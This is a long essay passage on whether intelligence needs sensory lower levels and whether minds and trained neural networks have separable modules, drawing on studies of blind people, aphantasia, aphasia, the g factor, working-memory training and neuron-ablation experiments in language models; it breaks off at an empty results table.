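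Yudkowsky called the addition story to some extent an "unfair analogy". Even if such a team would fail for the reason he gives, AI researchers might have failed for a different one. The story is also unfair to the imaginary team, since anyone who studied their table could work out the rule from its regularities. He wrote of intelligence without senses that "we tried it and it didn't work", but admitted that the same argument would rule out AI that can't recognise faces or walk on two legs. He also accepted that reasoning may have evolved to use the senses partly because they were already there.

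Yudkowsky's case rests on what the senses contribute to reasoning. Suppose someone believes that all penguins are green and hears about a red object. They can conclude, without picturing anything, that it isn't a penguin. But Yudkowsky points out that they know red conflicts with green from having seen both colours. He adds that a whole line of reasoning may need imagery even if some of its steps don't. People also use sensory imagery to reason about abstract things, for instance by picturing a choice in a computer program as a fork in a path.

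### Three kinds of dependence

The penguin and the forking path support different claims, because an upper level can depend on a lower one in at least three ways:

- In building: evolution or a designer has to make the lower level first.
- In learning: the lower level has to be there while the system learns the upper one.
- In running: the lower level has to be working whenever the upper one is in use.

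A higher level of thinking can depend on a lower one while it is being learned, but not when it runs afterwards. Masons building a stone arch need a wooden frame to hold up the stones, but they remove it once the arch is complete. Similarly, a woman who loses her eyes at thirty may still be able to picture her brother's face. She needed her eyes to learn what he looks like, but she doesn't need them to remember it. In Yudkowsky's examples, the conflict between red and green is a case of dependence in learning, and the forking path is a case of dependence in running.

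### Does the lower level have to come first?

Yudkowsky has a good argument that the higher levels depended on the lower ones during evolution. Suppose an eye needs five genes, and each is present independently in 20 per cent of a population. Only 1 in 3,125 members of the population (0.2⁵) will have all five. Natural selection can hardly favour a gene that is useful only alongside four others this rare, so the earlier parts of a complex organ must already have become common for other reasons. By the same reasoning, concepts could evolve in small steps only in animals that already had elaborate senses.

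He did not think human designers had to follow this order, since they can plan several parts at once. He expected a successful AI project to start with crude versions of all the subsystems and improve them from there.

Engineers built AI systems in an order even further from his stack. To make a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, they often train a language model on text first. They then attach an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into a form the language model can use. The language model can answer questions and solve problems before it has any senses. The need to build the lower levels first therefore seems to be a constraint on evolution that does not apply to AI.

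Programmers also didn't have to write the sensory level themselves, though Yudkowsky had expected they would. He wanted a sensory modality for code that would perceive two differently written programs as the same program if they produced the same sequence of numbers. *Sensory modality for code*, a later forum post, tries to specify one by analogy with the vision system of a football-playing robot, which ignores the other robots' texture and passes on their positions, but it gets stuck on how to separate what code does from how it is written. Language models learned to write programs from examples without anyone first solving that problem by hand.

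### Learning without the senses

People blind from birth provide a natural test of whether learning concepts depends on the senses. *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour.

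The blind participants' pattern of answers suggested that they had inferred much of what they knew from an animal's kind and habitat. If they had simply remembered what sighted people told them, colour should have been one of their best subjects, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to describe in words. A second study, by Kim and other colleagues in 2021, found that blind adults understood how colour works even when they had missed some facts about it. They were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are.

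This is only a partial test of Yudkowsky's theory, because the theory requires a suitable set of modalities that need not include sight. People born blind still have touch, hearing and a body that moves around.

A language model trained only on text is a much stronger counterexample. Its input is a series of numbers that stand for words and pieces of words, and these numbers are as arbitrary as G0025. Such models receive no sensory input, yet they learned to answer questions, follow arguments and write programs. They appear to be the kind of intelligence without senses that earlier attempts had failed to produce.

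Language models might still have learned worse concepts than they would have with senses. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, comparing each of seven language models with a version that had been further trained on pictures. Every model read a written description of a scene and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers replaced words in the questions with broader ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To score a point, a model also had to correctly answer four more questions in which an unrelated word replaced "dog".

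The version with visual training did better in six of the seven pairs, even though the test contained no pictures. But when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether, say, a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The researchers also measured how similar each model's internal representations of different concepts were to one another. Within each pair, the two models' results had a correlation between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that the similarities ranked in exactly the same order. Visual training had made the models better at using their knowledge of categories while hardly changing that knowledge. In earlier studies, though, visual training lowered performance on text-only tasks more often than it raised it.

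In models that combine vision and language, language tends to dominate. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which the language component overrode the image encoder, so the model sometimes answered without relying on the picture. This is a fault in a system meant to use pictures, but it also indicates how much a model can learn from language alone.

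The lack of grounding is easiest to see in physical understanding. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tested whether multimodal models could work out an unfamiliar physical regularity from examples that contradicted their training, and they could do so only weakly. When the examples were videos without questions and answers in text, accuracy fell significantly for almost all the models, and it fell further for larger ones. Four models kept their accuracy. The others' ability seems to have come mostly from the text. These were 2025 models, some of them small, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

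Language models may not count as minds without senses, because people with senses wrote nearly all of the models' training text. Their descriptions of roads, lemons and light bulbs already reflect what they saw and touched. A model trained on that text may be learning from its writers' senses, much as blind people learn about colour partly from sighted speakers. So the evidence shows that a learner can acquire a great many concepts without its own senses, but not that it could have done so if nobody had ever had senses.

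### Thinking without mental images

A mind that has already learned its concepts might still need sensory imagery to think with them. Between 1 and 4 per cent of people report having no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. If tasks such as mentally rotating a shape required imagery, these people should fail at them. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) cites earlier studies in which they did almost as well as everyone else and often reported using verbal strategies.

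McCarty and Morales gave people and language models a task that psychologists had thought nobody could do without mental pictures. In one example, the participant imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. There were 60 items, 48 of them new, so the models could not have memorised all the answers. One hundred people each listened to recordings of 15 items and were not allowed to draw. Another 376 people and the two researchers rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer fitted a drawing of the intended result.

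The human participants averaged 2.85, GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65. Those who reported more vivid imagery did no better than the others. The one participant with the lowest possible score for vividness came fifth out of the 100. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13 when it worked in words alone, and 2.77 when the researchers had it generate a picture at each step.

This is good evidence that the task doesn't need conscious pictures, but weaker evidence about whether language alone is enough. The best models had probably trained on images as well as text, though the companies don't disclose how they built them. The closest to a controlled comparison was between Qwen 3, a text model that scored 1.58, and Qwen 3 VL, a related model also trained on images, which scored 1.99. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and both scores were too low to reveal much. The models could also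 write out long chains of reasoning, whereas the people had to keep the whole shape in mind.

*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) is less favourable to the models. It separates imagery of objects, such as their colour and texture, from spatial imagery, which concerns position and movement. It claims that language models reason well with verbal descriptions but have no built-in mechanism for transformations such as rotating a solid object. The two papers can both be right, because turning a flat letter by 90 degrees is easy to describe in words but turning an irregular solid by 35 degrees is not. The distinction between object and spatial imagery also complicates the evidence from aphantasia, because people who can't picture objects may have normal spatial imagery.

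In people, the levels may be too closely connected for one to sit on top of another. Houston (2002), in *RE*, an email reply to Yudkowsky's draft, said that the thought level looked much like working memory, which psychologists had divided into a store for speech and a store for images and locations. He cited brain-imaging studies in which areas at the front and back of the brain kept the contents of working memory active by stimulating each other. If that is correct, holding a thought in mind uses upper and lower levels at the same time.

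### Lower levels that training creates

All this evidence is compatible with the idea that thinking needs lower levels, because language models may have acquired those levels through training.

Addition provides a small example. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on incomplete tables of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96, so that 96 + 2 = 1. At first the networks memorised the answers they had seen and failed on the rest. After much more training, they began to get the missing answers right. The researchers plotted how a network trained on addition represented the numbers and found chains in which each step added 8. The network had moved from something like the expert system's list of sums to a general method.

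Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, found something closer to a sensory level. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal in the new position.

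This experiment suggests how to decide between two explanations of what language models have achieved. Either reasoning needs no lower level because patterns among words are enough, or training builds the lower level that programmers left out. If training builds it, researchers should be able to find an internal state that tracks the thing a text describes, and changing that state should change the model's conclusions to match. Otherwise, there should be no such state, or changing it should have little effect on the conclusions. Unfamiliar cases offer another test, because a model that works out the layout of a scene should be able to handle an arrangement that nobody has described, provided it is no more complicated than familiar ones.

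The evidence favours the second reading for small networks but is more mixed for large language models. Results on the 48 new items in the imagery task suggest that the best models can work out some unfamiliar layouts, and McCarty and Morales cite earlier findings that text-only models can represent spatial concepts. But the poor results with unfamiliar physics suggest that whatever lower levels multimodal models have are incomplete. Training might well produce a usable representation of where things are before one of how they move and collide.

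### Improving an upper level on its own

Of the three kinds of dependence, dependence in running is the best supported, though in a weaker form than Yudkowsky proposed. The Othello network needs some representation of the board whenever it predicts a move, since changing the representation changes the prediction. A mind thinking about a triangular light bulb probably needs some representation of its shape, but that representation doesn't have to be pictorial, come from the mind's own senses or be built by a programmer. Dependence in learning holds only in the sense that a learner needs material with enough structure, which text can supply.

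A higher level of thinking can depend on a lower one and still improve without the lower one improving first. GPT-5 has a setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. Changing this setting doesn't retrain the network, so what it has learned stays the same. McCarty and Morales found that more reasoning made GPT-5's answers in the imagery task much better, with its score rising from 2.04 at the minimal setting to 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at high.

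The lower level can still limit the gain. When o3 had to work from generated pictures, it scored 2.77 at both medium and high effort, perhaps because the image generator often combined the shapes wrongly. This is only a hint, since GPT-5's improvement from medium to high wasn't statistically significant either. But we would expect such a limit if the higher level depends on the lower one while the model is running. If a model has attached the J to the wrong side of the D, thinking longer won't turn the result into an umbrella unless the model corrects the shape.

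## What do human minds show about separable parts?

Much of what people know has no effect on what they perceive, but they can use almost any of it when they reason. Jerry Fodor based a theory of the mind's parts on this difference, and psychologists have disputed it ever since.

### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor divided the mind into input systems, such as vision and speech perception, and central systems, which settle what to believe and do. He thought that input systems are modules and central systems are not. A module in his sense deals with a narrow subject and works fast. It starts automatically, which is why people who know English can't choose to hear it as noise. The rest of the mind gets its fairly simple results but not the steps in between. A module also has its own brain circuits, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on much the same schedule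 in everyone.

A system can lack some of these features and still count as a module. Encapsulation, the most important feature, helps explain some of the others. A system that uses little information has less to process, so it can work quickly. If a person's wishes can't affect it, it will run whether or not the person wants it to.

General reasoning is different because any belief may be relevant to any other. Someone wondering why a neighbour's bins are still out might think of a bank holiday, a strike in the news or an ambulance in the night. How well a belief is supported also depends on the whole set of beliefs it belongs to. A detective may prefer one culprit to three because that makes the whole story simpler. A system closed to outside information could not reason in either way, so Fodor concluded that general reasoning is not modular.

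Fodor thought this was bad news for psychology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a module behaves in isolation much as it does in place, so researchers can study it alone, but they can't do this with a process that might use anything the person knows. The same property would help an engineer, who could test a better module alone and expect it to work once installed. Fodor's argument is compatible with improving general reasoning. If a person has one general system for weighing evidence, improving it could help them with every subject.

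Even perception may not be fully closed to the rest of the mind. Suppose a cough replaces the first sound of a word in a recording, leaving "-eel is on the axle". Listeners hear "wheel". If the last word is "orange", they hear "peel". Their knowledge of axles and oranges seems to affect what they hear. Other apparent cases are weaker. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light one did. When researchers told participants to go only by how the distance looked, the effect disappeared, so the effort had probably changed their judgement, not their vision. Overall, perception looks nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with weak links to the rest of the mind.

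### Massive modularity

Other theorists think that modules make up the whole mind, including the parts that reason and plan. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued for this view, known as massive modularity, in the early 1990s. Our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, avoid predators, choose mates and detect cheats. If a specialised mechanism solves each problem faster and more reliably than a general one, natural selection should have produced a mind with many such mechanisms.

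The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2006 that the mind, being complex and evolved, probably consists of parts that selection can change separately. Complex organisms evolve in small steps, and he thinks this is possible only if selection can change one part without changing the others. He goes further than Simon, whose similar argument about stable subassemblies doesn't require the finished parts to remain separately modifiable.

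Some biological traits don't meet that requirement. The developmental processes that make the rest of the body symmetrical also give people two lungs, so evolution couldn't easily change the number of lungs alone. The way brains grow also seems to prevent selection from enlarging one area without enlarging others. Selection might therefore be unable to improve one mental ability without affecting related ones.

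The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out a different weakness in Cosmides and Tooby's argument, which is that a few general mechanisms might do just as well as specialised modules if they could use a library of specialised programs. A chess player and a plumber may reason with the same mechanisms and differ in what they have learned. On that view, someone can improve at one subject by adding to the library, without any new module.

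Carruthers also argued that a mind that had to search everything it knows would never finish, so its systems must be closed to at least some information. Samuels replied that a system can have access to all of that information and still search only a small part of it. A good method of choosing where to look can also keep a search short, without closing off any information.

Fodor also argued that if every system is specialised, something general would have to decide which system receives which input. The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered that systems could post their results in a shared space, where each specialist picks up whatever fits it, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. But reasoning also combines subjects, as when someone uses geometry to settle a quarrel over a garden fence. Carruthers suggested that language does the combining, but the evidence from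 aphasia described below counts against this.

There is little direct evidence for specialised reasoning modules. The best-known candidate is a mechanism for detecting cheats in social exchanges. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble reasoning about such exchanges also have other social impairments.

Some of the dispute is about the word "module". In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban dropped Fodor's list of features and defined modules by functional specialisation, meaning that each evolved to do a particular job. They compared modules to organs such as the skin, liver and eye, which are all specialised but don't fit a single list of features. Under this definition, a module can use plenty of outside information, as long as the information is in a form the module can process. They considered it more useful to ask what a system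 computes than whether it is modular.

In 2022 the psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued that the two sides of the modularity debate were arguing about different things. In their view, natural selection produces minds made of functionally specialised mechanisms. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replied that this overlooks real empirical disagreements. Many supporters of massive modularity also claim that each mechanism handles a narrow range of subjects, which could be false.

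The looser definition makes massive modularity easier to believe but less informative about whether parts of the mind can be improved separately. The liver, for example, is a specialised organ, but a surgeon who replaces one usually has to suppress the patient's immune system too.

### Networks for language, hard problems and other minds

Brain research gives better evidence of separate parts than these general arguments do. Researchers use functional MRI to infer which brain areas are more active during a task from changes in blood flow. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, a 2024 review by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, describes three networks. The language network, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to speech, writing and sign language. The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides, responds to many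 kinds of difficult tasks, including arithmetic, solving unfamiliar problems and holding information in working memory. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe or want.

The language network responds very little while people do arithmetic, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports a test of the last case in which 43 people listened to stories, watched silent films about characters' thoughts and listened to a factual text. Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked the material about thoughts whether or not it was in words, and tracked the factual text only weakly. However, *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* cites an analysis of many imaging studies that found some overlap between areas for understanding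 meaning and areas for understanding other minds, possibly because the tests of meaning included stories about people.

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs, so researchers also study people with brain damage. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network responds when people judge pictures of events, but that people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still make these judgements.

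Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients with brain damage. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage lay in the multiple-demand network and how much in the language network. More damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a greater loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language network did not. The reverse was true for a test of verbal fluency.

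A larger study supports only part of this account. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the missing piece of a pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially those with damage on the right side. That fits a special role for the frontal lobes but leaves the parietal areas' contribution less certain.

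Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, is the clearest test of whether reasoning can survive without language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, studied two men with extensive damage to the language areas. The men could not reliably tell who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task, they had to work out a rule from examples, such as [5, 7] becoming [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] becoming [8, 6, 8], and apply it to a new list. One man solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, which did not differ significantly from healthy people's results. On pattern puzzles, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

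Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy people. The language network responded only slightly to the work of finding a rule. It responded strongly when people read logical arguments, as it does for any sentence, but harder logic did not increase the response. Finding a rule engaged the multiple-demand network, whereas harder logical arguments engaged other areas. So reasoning itself may have several parts.

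Other patients show the opposite. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes people who reason poorly and do very badly even at matching single words to pictures. It argues that patients in the famous cases had mainly lost grammar, and might still have been able to talk to themselves silently. Kean and colleagues plausibly explain such correlations by noting that a stroke can damage language areas and neighbouring reasoning areas together. But they emphasise scores on sentences and grammar, so their two patients don't fully answer the objection about single words. They also could not give the patients verbal logic problems, and relied on pattern puzzles that mix rule-finding with deduction.

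People can also retain language abilities when their reasoning is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues note that many people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities but can still process word meanings and sentence structure.

Some abilities that seem distinct are hard to separate. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* compared patients with healthy people on several tests of planning and mental control. The patients did worse, but once the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the differences were no longer significant, except on a test of recognising social blunders. Several executive functions may therefore depend on one shared system, while social reasoning needs something else.

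### What a double dissociation proves

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one kind of damage impairs ability A but spares B, and another kind impairs B but spares A. Either pattern alone is weak evidence that the abilities are separate. A patient who can add but can't do algebra may have lost some general capacity, since algebra is harder. But losing a general capacity would impair the harder task first, so it can't also explain a second patient who can do algebra but can't add.

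A double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities depend on separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work showing that double dissociations can arise in simulated networks that spread processing across many units, with no separate component for either ability.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how damaging parts of a system can mislead researchers about what those parts do. They simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to need an operation that the others did not. A neuroscientist might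 wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has a Donkey Kong part and a Space Invaders part.

The evidence about language is stronger, because researchers have tested the language network on dozens of tasks with different content. Jonas and Kording thought that damage to larger circuits, such as the whole graphics chip, might show roughly which parts do what. Their example is mainly a reason not to name a part after the task that fails when it is damaged. A patient called JB, for instance, could no longer hold words briefly in memory. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* treats her case as evidence for a separate verbal store, but adds that more complex abilities may not divide so neatly.

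Two abilities can show a double dissociation without each having its own brain area. The area best known for recognising faces also responds to cars and birds. *From Action to Cognition* argues that studies of brain damage identify functional components, which may share brain areas with other components.

Two parts that show a double dissociation may still depend on each other when both are healthy. Kean and colleagues stress that the language network constantly exchanges information with systems for knowledge and reasoning. *Dynamic reorganization of task-related network interactions in post-stroke aphasia recovery* describes how the multiple-demand network joins in when language tasks become difficult. Someone with a better multiple-demand network might therefore understand speech better in a noisy room, even though damage to that network would leave their grammar intact.

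### Specialised areas and general learning

Adult brains might have specialised areas even if evolution supplied only a general way of learning. Nearly all of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has a similar layered structure. On this view, each area becomes specialised because of the signals it receives.

Experiments on ferrets provide the best-known evidence. *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes redirecting nerve fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly. In people blind from birth, areas that normally process vision respond to touch and language.

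Reading is an even clearer case of specialisation through learning. Literate adults have an area on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and most people could not read until recently, so evolution can't have produced a module for reading.

The cortex has some organization before learning begins. The reading area appears in nearly the same place in everyone. *Connectivity Precedes Function in the Development of the Visual Word Form Area* (Saygin, Osher and colleagues, 2016) found that children's brain connections at age five predicted where their reading area would be at age eight, after they had learned to read. Inherited wiring seems to guide where learned skills develop in the cortex. Some supporters of massive modularity, such as Carruthers, also don't require modules to be innate.

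The separation between language and reasoning appears early. Fedorenko and colleagues cite evidence of it in children as young as four, though nobody has yet been able to track how it forms in toddlers. They also describe deaf children whose parents didn't sign, some of whom spent years with little or no language. This harmed and delayed parts of their thinking, but they could still learn mathematics and reason about causes. Language evidently helps reasoning develop, even though mature reasoning can continue without it.

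One general learning process could build all of a mind's separable, specialised parts. If it does, a teacher can still improve one existing skill, such as reading. A change to the learning process, such as one that let a child learn more from each example, could improve every part the child developed afterwards.

### The common factor g

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. In typical sets of tests, g accounts for roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. Some critics of massive modularity cite these correlations as evidence of a general mechanism, but there are at least three explanations for them.

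Spearman attributed the correlations between tests to a shared cause, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. More recent candidates include how fast or reliably nerve cells carry signals, and genes that affect the whole brain. If two tests have a correlation of 0.4 only because a shared cause influences both equally, each test has a correlation of √0.4, or about 0.63, with that cause. Raising the cause by one standard deviation would then raise each score by about 0.63 standard deviations.

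Another English psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general part. Suppose minds have 100 parts, and the quality of each part varies independently from person to person with the same variance *v*, so someone with a good first part is no more likely than anyone else to have a good second part. Each task uses 40 parts drawn at random, and a person's score is the sum of the qualities of those parts.

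Each of the 40 parts used in one task has a 40 per cent chance of being used in another, so two tasks share 40 × 0.4 = 16 parts on average. The shared parts give the two scores a covariance of 16*v*. Each score has a variance of 40*v*. The average correlation is therefore:

*r* = 16*v* / 40*v* = 0.4

Because the number of shared parts varies, most pairs of tasks would have correlations between about 0.28 and 0.52. If people took ten such tests, the largest dimension would capture about (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46 per cent, of the variation. This would look just like a strong g, even though a given part has only about one chance in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰) of contributing to all ten tests.

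Improving one of these parts would raise scores much less than improving Spearman's shared cause. The standard deviation of a score is √40, or about 6.3, times that of a part, so raising one part by one standard deviation would raise scores by 0.16 standard deviations on the tasks that use it and would not change scores on the other 60 per cent of tasks.

A third explanation is mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed it in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child guess the meanings of new words.

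In a simplified version with two abilities, let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be the levels they would reach without any help from each other. Let *c* be the strength of the help. The abilities then settle at:

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *cx*₂

*x*₂ = *K*₂ + *cx*₁

Even if *K*₁ and *K*₂ are independent and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2*c* / (1 + *c*²), which is about 0.38 when *c* is 0.2. With the same *c*, raising *K*₁ by 1 raises the first ability by about 1.04 and the second by about 0.21. The second ability therefore improves without any direct work on it, though this may take years of development.

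There is some evidence of this kind of growth. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) twice tested 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. But a third factor, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both patterns.

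The correlations alone don't show which account is right. In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) argued that statistical analysis of test scores cannot distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's. The explanations are also compatible, since a mind could have some overlapping parts, some parts that help each other grow, and some causes that affect everything.

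So the existence of g can't tell us whether the mind has a general part, how many parts it has, or whether improving one would help the others. The same is true of the common factor in AI benchmark scores. This limits what g can contribute to the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky about how fast an AI could improve itself. Researchers can only learn whether a part can be improved separately by trying to improve it.

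### Training working memory

Researchers tried training working memory because people who do well on tests of it also tend to reason well. The usual training task is the n-back, in which a person sees or hears a series of items and has to spot when one matches the item *n* steps earlier. With *n* set to 2, the second K in the series K, T, K is a match. The program raises *n* as the person improves. A well-publicised 2008 study reported that a few weeks of this training also raised fluid intelligence.

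Later evidence is much less encouraging. *Working Memory Training Revisited* (Soveri, Antfolk and colleagues, 2017) combined 33 randomised trials of n-back training. People improved by 0.62 standard deviations on versions of the n-back they had not practised, but by only 0.24 on other working-memory tasks and 0.16 on tests of fluid intelligence. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, 0.16 is a little over two points.

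Even that may be too high, because some of these studies compared trained people with others who did nothing, and people who spend weeks on a programme may try harder at the final test or expect to do better. In *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) analysed 87 publications on many kinds of working-memory training. The benefit to nonverbal ability was about 0.20 standard deviations compared with people who did nothing, but about 0.05 compared with people who did another activity. The smaller figure is less than one IQ point and was not statistically significant.

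In Thomson's model, if training improved all 40 parts behind one task equally, a second task that correlates with it at 0.4 would gain 40 per cent as much, because it uses 16 of those parts. A gain of 0.62 on the n-back should then produce a gain of about 0.25 on a reasoning test. The actual gain seems to be smaller, so practice probably improves skills specific to the n-back, such as a good way of rehearsing the letters, more than parts that other tasks share.

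A larger working memory might still improve reasoning, even though the training didn't. The small gains on other working-memory tasks suggest that training barely enlarged working memory. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that studies with larger gains in working memory had no larger gains in other abilities, but such a relationship would have been hard to detect with gains this small. The trials do show that a part of the mind can be distinguishable, and can even fail alone, without any known exercise that substantially improves it.

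### Schooling

School has much larger and broader effects. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points.

The estimate depends on how researchers separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of cleverer children to stay at school longer. Studies that adjusted for an earlier intelligence test found a gain of about 1.2 points per year of schooling. Those that used changes in the law, such as a higher school-leaving age, found about 2.1. Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. These studies found about 5.2. Researchers usually tested this last group in childhood, so part of the gain might fade.

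Schooling could raise IQ by improving some general capacity or by improving many particular skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. After they adjusted for the score at 11, the best-fitting model was one in which education affected particular tests directly and did not act through g. If that is right, schooling improves several abilities without first improving a common cause.

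IQ scores are weak evidence that gains in separate abilities add up. An IQ score combines the results of separate tests, so better vocabulary and better arithmetic each raise it even if neither makes the other more useful. In a job that needs both, such as explaining a budget to the public, improving both could help more or less than the sum of the benefits from improving each alone.

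## Do trained neural networks develop separate modules?

A standard language model has no built-in part for grammar or arithmetic. Every word passes through the same network layers, and training can adjust any connection to improve any prediction. If such a model has separate parts for different abilities, they must have formed during training.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for separate modules in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They used 46 tasks from four domains, and linked each domain to a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and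 nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

### Finding the neurons that matter for a task

Han and colleagues studied the units, often called neurons, in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes one word at a time. They left out the attention heads, which carry information between words.

To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used attribution patching, which compares two nearly identical problems with different answers. Take the sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and one neuron with invented values:

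1. The researchers run the model on "86 + 15 =" and record the neuron's activity, say 2.0.
2. They run it on "86 + 16 =" and record the activity again, say 0.5. The difference is 1.5.
3. They measure how strongly the model prefers the answer 101 to 102, and calculate how much that preference would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. Suppose the slope is 0.3.
4. They multiply the difference by the slope. The result, 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, estimates how much the neuron's response to this particular sum pushes the model towards 101.

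A neuron that reacts to the changed digit but doesn't influence the answer scores near zero, because its slope is near zero. So does a neuron that influences the answer but has the same activity for both sums. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, usually about a thousand, and kept the top 0.1 per cent, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

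The largest model has about 2.5 million of these neurons, so replacing them one at a time would take about 2.5 million runs for each pair of sums. Attribution patching needs far less computation because a single backward pass through the network gives all the slopes. But it assumes that each neuron's effect is linear. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, a small change to one of them makes little difference. Both may get low scores, even though removing both would make the answer wrong.

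### Overlap and damage

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both tasks' sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. With sets of 1,000 neurons, two tasks from the same domain share about 230, so even they rely mostly on different top neurons. Two tasks from different domains share about 60, far more than the one or so that two random sets would share.

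The pattern of overlaps still matched the four domains well. When a clustering program sorted the tasks by overlap alone, its groups matched the domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the neurons for the different domains lay in the same middle and later layers rather than in separate regions. Only the language neurons were also common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the model first works out what a sentence means and then reasons about it.

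They then used ablation to test what the neurons do. For example, they might take the top neurons for multiplication, run the model on 86 + 15, and set those neurons to the activity they would have had for 86 + 16. If addition relies on the same neurons, the model should make more mistakes. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

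| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
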